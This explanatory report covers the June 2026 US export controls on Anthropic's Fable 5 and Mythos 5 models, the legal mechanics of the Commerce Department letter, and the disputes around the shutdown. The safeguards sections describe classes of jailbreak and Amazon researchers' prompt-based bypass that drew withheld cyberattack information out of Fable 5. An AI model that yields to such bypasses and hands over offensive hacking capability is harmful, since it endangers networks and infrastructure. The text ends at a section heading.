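# The June 2026 US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Five Eyes warning on AI cyberattacks

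## The models, the agencies and the order of events

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two newest AI models of the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. Ten days later, the cyber security agencies of the United States and four allies warned that the most advanced AI models would transform hacking within months. Were the two events connected?

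### Three models and Project Glasswing

Anthropic sells its large language models under the name Claude. These are programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions and write computer code. With access to tools, a model can also work as an agent, carrying out a long task on a computer with little supervision. A model that writes software well also tends to be good at finding mistakes in it. Mistakes that let an intruder into a system are called vulnerabilities, and code that takes advantage of one is called an exploit. A model that finds vulnerabilities is useful both to defenders, who want to fix them, and to attackers, who want to use them to break in.

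In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a general release, as Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Members of the access programme, Project Glasswing, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part of the work.

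The programme began with roughly 50 partners. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, which brought the total to about 200. The whole programme is often described as having 150 partners, for instance in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, but that figure matches only the second group. The later order against access by foreign nationals was bound to affect the foreign partners. In the same June 2 post, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic had therefore published a forecast quite close to the allied agencies' warning ten days before the export controls.

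Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version released to the general public, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each exchange. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, which is the collection of a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happens in under 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 is effectively equal to Mythos 5.

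Mythos 5 is the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. At first, only Glasswing partners could use it, as a replacement for Mythos Preview. Anthropic told them to expect comparable or somewhat stronger performance in most cases, at less than half the price. These vetted defenders therefore got a modest improvement on June 9. The larger change was that anyone with an account could now use a model of this class, with classifiers restricting access to its hacking skills.

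Anthropic's confidence in those classifiers seems to have grown quickly. On June 2 it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it judged its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it released Fable 5 with safeguards it described as stricter than ideal, which blocked many harmless requests in order to catch harmful ones. Still, anyone who doubted the release could cite the June 2 post.

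### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary greatly in what they get a model to do, and much of the later argument depends on that difference.

Fable 5's classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as a request to chain several exploits into an attack. They also block ambiguous requests for ordinary security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which could help either attackers or defenders. In addition, they block a wide band of requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in this margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, so it may give an attacker very little. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A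 universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would come close to giving whoever found it access to Mythos 5.

Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for universal jailbreaks under a bounty paid by Anthropic and found none. On the day of release, Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. The company also wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely, and it keeps traffic on these models for 30 days partly for that purpose.

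In June there was no agreed scale for rating how severe a bypass of a model's safeguards was. A developer could consider a successful bypass harmless because it reached only into the safety margin, while an official could conclude from the same bypass that the safeguards had failed. The June 12 order followed a report of such a bypass by researchers at Amazon.

### The agencies

Two of the agencies involved belong to the US Department of Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian technology and on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It decides which exports need a licence and can refuse to grant one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the nearest American counterpart to UK AISI, tests frontier AI models, the most capable at the time, and works with the companies that build them. Its technical staff can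 examine a model's safeguards, but BIS has the legal power to restrict the model.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

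The NSA and CISA issued the June 22 warning with their partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CyberScoop names David Imbordino, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, and Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, among the signatories. The controls and the warning therefore came from different parts of the US government. Officials could still have coordinated them, since departments consult each other and all answer to the White House, but the close dates alone don't show a connection.

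Agencies in at least two of the five countries had first-hand experience with this family of models. In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access through UK AISI.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The NSA was using the model while its parent department, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), was arguing in court that Anthropic's products were a danger to national security. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that ruled out certain uses. The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department wanted to replace those limits with a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous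 warfare.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic did not agree, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a possible route for sabotage or spying and the second that it was indispensable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later counted that contradiction against the government in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation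 the same day, and formal notice followed in early March.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes that lead to different courts. On March 26 the district court in San Francisco suspended the president's directive and one of the designations. The government appealed on April 2, and a day later the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On April 8 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government. This was still the case on June 12.

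The courts' final rulings since then also diverge. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform military tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on November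 20, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), judged from the court's record that it would probably grant a rehearing. For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

The June export controls and the Pentagon's earlier measure against Anthropic rest on different worries, though the hostility of February is a fair reason to ask about motive. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic might hold its product back from the military. The Commerce Department issued the June order under a different body of law, out of concern about who else might get the product. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government had also been improving. In April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss government use of Mythos, and both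 sides described the meeting to Axios as productive.

### The June 2 Executive Order

As part of that thaw, the administration worked out a policy on frontier models while in close contact with the company. President Trump signed it on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). One of the order's two main parts concerns defence. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting government networks and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches.

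The other part concerns new models. Officials were to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to design all this. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through its standards institute, and the text does not mention BIS.

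Two provisions of the order are relevant to the Commerce Department's restrictions ten days later. The section on new models states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model, but the order's general provisions preserve the powers that other laws already give to departments. Export control is one of those powers, so a Commerce Department licence requirement could go against the order's voluntary approach without breaching its wording. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary scheme. Anthropic released its models one week into that period, and the Commerce Department restricted them three days later, when officials were not yet required to have an agreed procedure for handling such a release.

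### Chronology

The NSA (2026) lists the Five Eyes statement under June 22, while New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), gives June 23, the local date there. Defense One gave only "Friday" for the notice to NSA analysts. Its "Monday" is the day of the statement, so that Friday was June 19.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
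| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409. Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disables them for everyone. |
| June 18 | Members of the House of Representatives send a letter about the restrictions. |
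| June 19 | Some NSA analysts learn that they will lose access to Mythos. |
| June 22 | The Five Eyes cyber security agencies publish their warning on frontier AI. |
| June 23 | A lawsuit over the restrictions begins. |
| June 24 | Defense One reports that parts of the NSA have lost Mythos 5. |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls on both models. |
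| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again to users worldwide. |

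## What the June 12 order required and why access ended for everyone

The Commerce Department's order was a letter dated June 12 from Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government did not publish it. Reuters saw a copy on June 15, and Bloomberg published it the next day. Until then, most accounts relied on Anthropic's paraphrase, that the order suspended access by "any foreign national". The letter was broader than the paraphrase for people outside the United States and slightly narrower for people inside it.

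### The terms of the letter

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). BIS grants such a licence to one applicant for particular transactions.

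The verbs have technical meanings, which Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. An export means sending or taking the model out of the United States. A re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it on within one foreign country. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) called an in-country transfer a "domestic transfer", which wrongly suggests a limit on Americans at home. The letter also covered "deemed" exports, in which a foreign person receives the technology inside the United States.

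Export lawyers call this kind of document an is-informed letter. Most export rules apply to anyone who ships a listed item, but BIS uses an is-informed letter to notify one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually to specific buyers. It describes the breadth of this order as unprecedented because the order applied to every foreign national in the world.

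Lutnick cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second, in section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lawyers dispute whether either power covers using an AI model over the internet.

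Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, while Bloomberg reported that it did not justify the need for the restrictions. Both reports are accurate, because Lutnick named the type of risk the regulation covers but offered no facts to show that the risk was real. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. No account of the letter gives a reason why concern about a few countries required licences for Canadians and Britons.

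Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also said that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Officials had told the company verbally about the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. In the letter, BIS explained how to apply for a licence through its online portal and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The letter was to remain in force until BIS sent another revising or rescinding it. Congress had little more information. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that the House members who wrote to the department on June 18 had pieced together the order's legal form from public accounts and conversations with experts.

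### The 90-minute deadline

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Several accounts say it then had about 90 minutes to comply. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) links that deadline to the letter. So does the complaint of Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the order, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

The more detailed accounts put that deadline earlier in the day. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). In *The week that changed AI*, written for Fortune, Herrera and Nolan (2026) also place the ultimatum before the export controls. They write that officials told Anthropic to either fix the bypass or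 remove the models. If the call came at 1 p.m., the 90 minutes ended at about 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived.

This sequence is more plausible than a 90-minute limit in the letter. The passage Bloomberg quoted contains no grace period. It requires a licence "prior to" any export, so on the department's reading, each further answer to a user in London was a potential violation. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and no one has reported that the department tried to penalise Anthropic for the delay.

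### One order, from the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department imposed a single measure, an export control that banned access by foreign nationals. Some reports give the impression that there were two measures, a White House order against foreign nationals and separate State Department export controls.

Lutnick, not the president, signed the letter, and a US official confirmed that his department had sent it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. Axios wrote that the White House "sent" the letter, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* called it a White House directive, and TechRadar called it an executive order. Attributing the letter to the White House is an understandable simplification, since White House officials took part in the events of June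 11 and 12.

There is less evidence for attributing the controls to the State Department. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, a short item in The American Conservative, does so without giving a source. Reuters, Bloomberg, Axios and Fortune together described the roles of the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the White House and the National Cyber Director, and none of them mentioned the State Department. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also attributed the controls to the Commerce Department and added only that the Treasury was becoming more involved.

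There is no public evidence that the State Department had any part in the June 12 letter, and testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also suggests it had none. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee in July that the controls had gone through no interagency review, and that is-informed letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review export licence applications, so the State Department could have had a say if Anthropic had applied for a licence. It also runs a separate licensing system for weapons, which may explain the mistake.

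### Deemed exports and four users

An export normally crosses a border, but the deemed export rule covers the case where a foreign engineer learns how to make something in California and could then take that knowledge home.

When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person", the law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If the company would need a licence to send the technology or code to that country, it needs one before sharing it with that person, even inside its own office.

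That final step usually makes nationality important. A company might be free to show a design to a German colleague but need a licence to show it to a Chinese one. The June 12 letter required a licence for every destination, so the requirement applied equally to German and Chinese users of Fable 5.

The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people granted asylum. Someone living in the country lawfully on a work or student visa is still a foreign person. Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" blurs this distinction, because a green-card holder from Brazil is still a Brazilian national. Kahn (2026) also blurred it in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* when he wrote that the directive covered Anthropic's "non-citizen employees".

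The table compares the letter with two simple ways of enforcing it, for four hypothetical people using Fable 5 on the afternoon of June 12. Using a model over the internet counts here as receiving it, as the department assumed.

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence? | Would blocking foreign internet addresses stop this user? | Would a citizens-only rule stop this user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Paris | Yes, because Paris is a foreign destination | Yes | No |
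| Canadian engineer in Toronto | Yes, because of both the place and the person | Yes | Yes |
| Indian citizen on a work visa in Seattle | Yes, as a deemed export to India | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident in Boston | No | No | Yes, without need |

The order also applied to Americans abroad. The letter covered "any destination worldwide" as well as any foreign person, and an export to France is still an export when the recipient is American.

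Blocking foreign addresses is quick and gives the right result for three of the four. It misses the engineer in Seattle, whose connection looks like any other from the United States. Privacy Pointers, in *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, makes the same point about a developer in Texas who might be a citizen or a visa holder. Blocking would also miss the Canadian if he used a virtual private network, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. A citizens-only rule would wrongly admit the American in Paris and lock out the permanent resident in Boston. To follow the letter exactly, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and legal status.

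### Why Anthropic disabled both models

Herrera and Nolan reported that Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality. Anthropic concluded that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone.

The difficulty extended beyond website users to the many businesses that reach Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An API request normally identifies the customer's account but not the person behind it, who could be an employee, a contractor or one of the customer's own clients. Sometimes an automated agent sends the request on its own. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies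 that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool that passes requests on. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, was one example.

Anthropic also faced criminal and civil penalties if it misjudged which users to block, and civil penalties under US export law do not depend on intent. If a partial block had missed thousands of visa holders, the company would have risked penalties each time one of them used the model.

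This reasoning fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, whose users were all Glasswing partners that Anthropic knew. Anthropic could have cut off the foreign organisations among them within hours, but the foreign employees of American partners would still have had access. Large banks and software companies have many such employees, and Anthropic would have needed each partner's help to separate them from other users, which it could hardly have arranged on a Friday night.

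The letter also covered Anthropic's own staff. Axios noted that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed access to its models. Giving foreign employees a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the working model, is also the clearest example of a deemed export, because they receive the technology itself and not just its answers. Turning off customers' access didn't address this, so Anthropic also had to keep foreign staff away from the two models until June 26, when the government exempted them for Mythos 5.

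According to the Anthropic source, officials demanded at 1 p.m., before they sent the letter, that the company take both models down for Americans and foreigners alike. Export law could not directly require this because it does not cover American citizens using software in the United States. The letter had the same effect by making it impractical to serve anyone. The public record does not show that officials chose the letter's scope for that purpose, but the outcome is unlikely to have surprised them.

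The shutdown extended to the cloud companies that resell Claude. According to The State of AI, Amazon's cloud business announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users of Bedrock, its AI service, and the models also disappeared from Microsoft's products. All other Anthropic models stayed available, so most customers could still use a good but weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners lost more, because Opus 4.8 was no substitute for Mythos 5 in security work. The letter did not name Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had just begun replacing it.

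### The narrower options

Could Anthropic have kept some users online? It had at least three possibilities, and none of them was available on the first night.

Identity checks would have matched the letter most closely. The research firm Forrester's *Total Recall* argued that Anthropic would not have needed to suspend all access if it had already collected its users' citizenship details. That seems mostly right, though it would have needed their locations too. Collecting such details afterwards is a much larger job. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An ordinary driving licence does not prove citizenship, so users would have had to produce a passport, a green card or something similar, and business customers would have had to provide the same proof for their employees. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* described speculation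 that identity checks the company was introducing could let proven US citizens back in, but doubted that they would bring the model back. No one has published an estimate of how long a full system would have taken. Weeks seems optimistic for the general public, although a smaller scheme for volunteers might have started sooner.

Access for selected American companies was more realistic. Defence contractors already keep foreign employees away from controlled designs, so some customers had the records and procedures needed to restrict access. Anthropic could have asked them to certify that only citizens and permanent residents in the United States would use the models, and to shut off any internal tool that gave others access. A well-prepared company might have done this in days, but one with thousands of engineers and dozens of connected systems would have needed longer. Anthropic would also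 have had to rely on its customers' certifications while bearing much of the legal risk itself.

The third route was to apply for licences, as the letter instructed. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* observed that, to restore normal service, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used the models. That might have been manageable for a known group of Glasswing partners, but it was unworkable for Fable 5, whose users changed by the hour. Licensing could also have been slow, because BIS's rules give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and other departments take part in the review. The Commerce Department could have chosen to move faster, but Anthropic could not count on that.

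Anthropic mostly negotiated instead. Its technical staff met officials almost every day after June 12, a person close to the company told Reuters. The first narrower arrangement came on June 26, when Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered "their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

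With that clause, the department replaced the nationality test with a test of employer for the narrow group that regained access, and Anthropic could apply it using the customer list it already had. An engineer on a work visa at a listed company could use Mythos 5 again, while an American citizen at an unlisted company could not. There was no such list for Fable 5, which stayed off until the department withdrew the whole requirement on June 30.

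## The administration's case for the restrictions

Lutnick gave some of the administration's reasons in his letter, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave others to Congress in July, and unnamed officials told reporters most of the rest. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and used to be the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest on-the-record account in a post on X on June 13. Together, these statements make a stronger argument than any of them does alone.

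### From a dangerous model to a recall

The administration's argument starts from Anthropic's own warnings. Herrera and Nolan wrote that the company had repeatedly described the hacking skills of Mythos models as superhuman. The models can find unknown flaws in code that human experts have studied for decades, and link several of them into a working attack without help. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that Sacks also said Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

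Fable 5 then made the same underlying model available to the public, with only its safeguards limiting what people could do with it. When critics objected that people can jailbreak every AI model, the administration answered that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than one in a weaker model's, because it exposes greater capabilities. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

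Lutnick's letter pointed to foreign military intelligence as a potential user of a bypass. Anthropic already barred access from China, so a licence requirement for China alone would have changed little. A foreign intelligence service could open an account through a front company in an allied country or in the United States. If the safeguards might fail and an attacker can pose as anyone, the surest remedy is to withdraw the model until the safeguards are fixed.

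Lutnick did not give that reason for the letter's breadth, but he seems to have wanted the models taken offline. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him back on the night of June 12 after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. This account of a private call comes from one unnamed official, but it is the best evidence that the administration intended the full shutdown rather than merely foresaw it. The same official said that Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction, and Quartz (2026) reported that Trump personally authorised the restriction.

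Even a modest chance of serious misuse could justify restricting a model before the technical merits are settled, because shutting down a safe model does much less harm than leaving an unsafe one running. If officials shut down a safe model, its users lose access for some weeks and then get it back. If they leave an unsafe one running, an intruder may use it to steal data or damage a power grid, or a rival may collect enough of its answers to train a copy, and no later order can undo any of that.

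Officials acted on this reasoning more than they explained it. The official who spoke to Axios came closest to stating it publicly, saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, to ensure that the government's national security apparatus was "hardened" enough. By this reasoning, delay is useful even without perfect safeguards, because agencies can repair their own systems in the meantime. The June 2 executive order had given them 30 days to make that work a priority, and only ten had passed when the restrictions began. But the restrictions also weakened this case by taking Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for such repairs.

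A further argument is that Anthropic didn't take a reported bypass seriously enough. The company relied on catching jailbreaks quickly rather than preventing them all, so its response to such a report was part of the safeguard. "The crux of the issue was the lack of seriousness", a person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico, and a senior official complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness". This may be the best part of the administration's case because it would apply regardless of how much the bypass unlocked, but it requires that Anthropic brushed off the warning, which the company disputes.

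### How Amazon's warning reached the White House

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, has put at least $13 billion into the company since 2023 and supplies much of its computing power. It was also among the first members of Project Glasswing. In the days after June 9, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold.

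Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. Their two sources familiar with Amazon said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threatened the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

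Politico reported instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Nolan (2026) found it unclear whether such a request had prompted the tests (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The two accounts may describe the same events, since an official who urges an executive to call the Treasury is in a sense asking for feedback. But they differ on whether the government went looking for a problem with Fable 5 or heard of one by chance.

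The Amazon report certainly exists. Anthropic gave it to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who discussed it with Axios under her own name and thought the government had overreacted. The accounts of Jassy's role come from unnamed sources. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details, and Kessler declined to confirm or deny the contact. Jassy very probably did give the warning, though, because the sources come from different groups. Officials described it to Politico, people familiar with Amazon described it to Fortune, and Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) cited one more person.

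The claim that other companies found the same problem has weaker support. Axios reported that at least five besides Amazon called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business wrote that Amazon and five others had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Neither outlet named the five, and Fox Business's claim conflicts with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The case for acting early requires only the more modest account in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, which says the Amazon report persuaded officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous capabilities were imminent.

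Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes the warning harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor, because a shutdown would hurt Amazon's own investment. Jassy may not have wanted a shutdown. He told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, a broader concern than an order against a single company would address.

### Whether Anthropic refused

By Friday morning, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were meeting to discuss the model. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei declined, saying the bypass was not serious. Sacks said the administration then "reluctantly" issued the export control. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

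Sacks presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, and Politico did not name him among the participants in that day's calls. But officials closer to the events gave a similar account. One told Politico that the administration turned to export controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, and that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a "bad decision".

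People close to Anthropic deny that there was any begging. One told Politico that the White House declared a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. Another said in Axios' *AI+* (2026) that the company immediately tried to find out what the threat was so it could fix it. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix an issue.

Officials asked for a repair and a withdrawal, and the accounts differ mainly on the repair. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and nobody on Anthropic's side has said that he offered to. Anthropic therefore appears not to have agreed to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon.

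The evidence that Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards is much weaker. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and far less dangerous than a general jailbreak. Officials could easily have heard that as a refusal, but he may have meant it as a reason to keep the model online while his staff worked on a fix. Anthropic also complained about missing details. The government may have withheld them on the first call, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding, and the company knew enough in later conversations to argue that other models could do the same thing.

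The two sides also disagree about how hard Amodei was to reach. Officials said he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company told Politico that the government first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. If so, officials had about four hours to persuade him before the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Politico describes a 24-hour effort to win the company's agreement, but in its chronology officials tried to reach Amodei only after Friday morning's meeting, so the 24 hours must include the government's own discussions.

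### SK Telecom and the report of Chinese access

Distrust of Anthropic had been building before Amazon's warning. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of a Washington Post report, the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials about 50 or so more. The total roughly matches the 150 new Glasswing partners that Anthropic announced on June 2. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says the additional organisations already had access when officials learned of them.

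One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's finding strengthened a case for controls that was already being made within the government.

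On June 13, Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Albergotti cited one unnamed person and wrote that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how it had done so or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the export controls.

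According to Nolan's summary of the Semafor report, the government suspected the group of having used the bypass that Amazon discovered, but Albergotti's article, in the version updated that evening, makes no such connection. Gizmodo suggested that the China-linked group was the South Korean company and that Anthropic had simply given it access. This is plausible, since both stories concern Mythos and an alleged Chinese connection, but no official has confirmed it. The group could also be the unauthorised outsiders who gained access to the restricted model in April using information from a data breach.

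The claim that a Chinese group obtained Mythos remains unverified. As Reuters and Bloomberg described it, the letter referred to a risk of diversion, not a known case. If SK Telecom was the source of the suspicion, the company was almost certainly using Mythos Preview, which the letter did not cover. The episode better explains why officials had stopped trusting Anthropic's choice of partners than why they needed to take Fable 5 away from the public.

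### What Lutnick and Kessler said later

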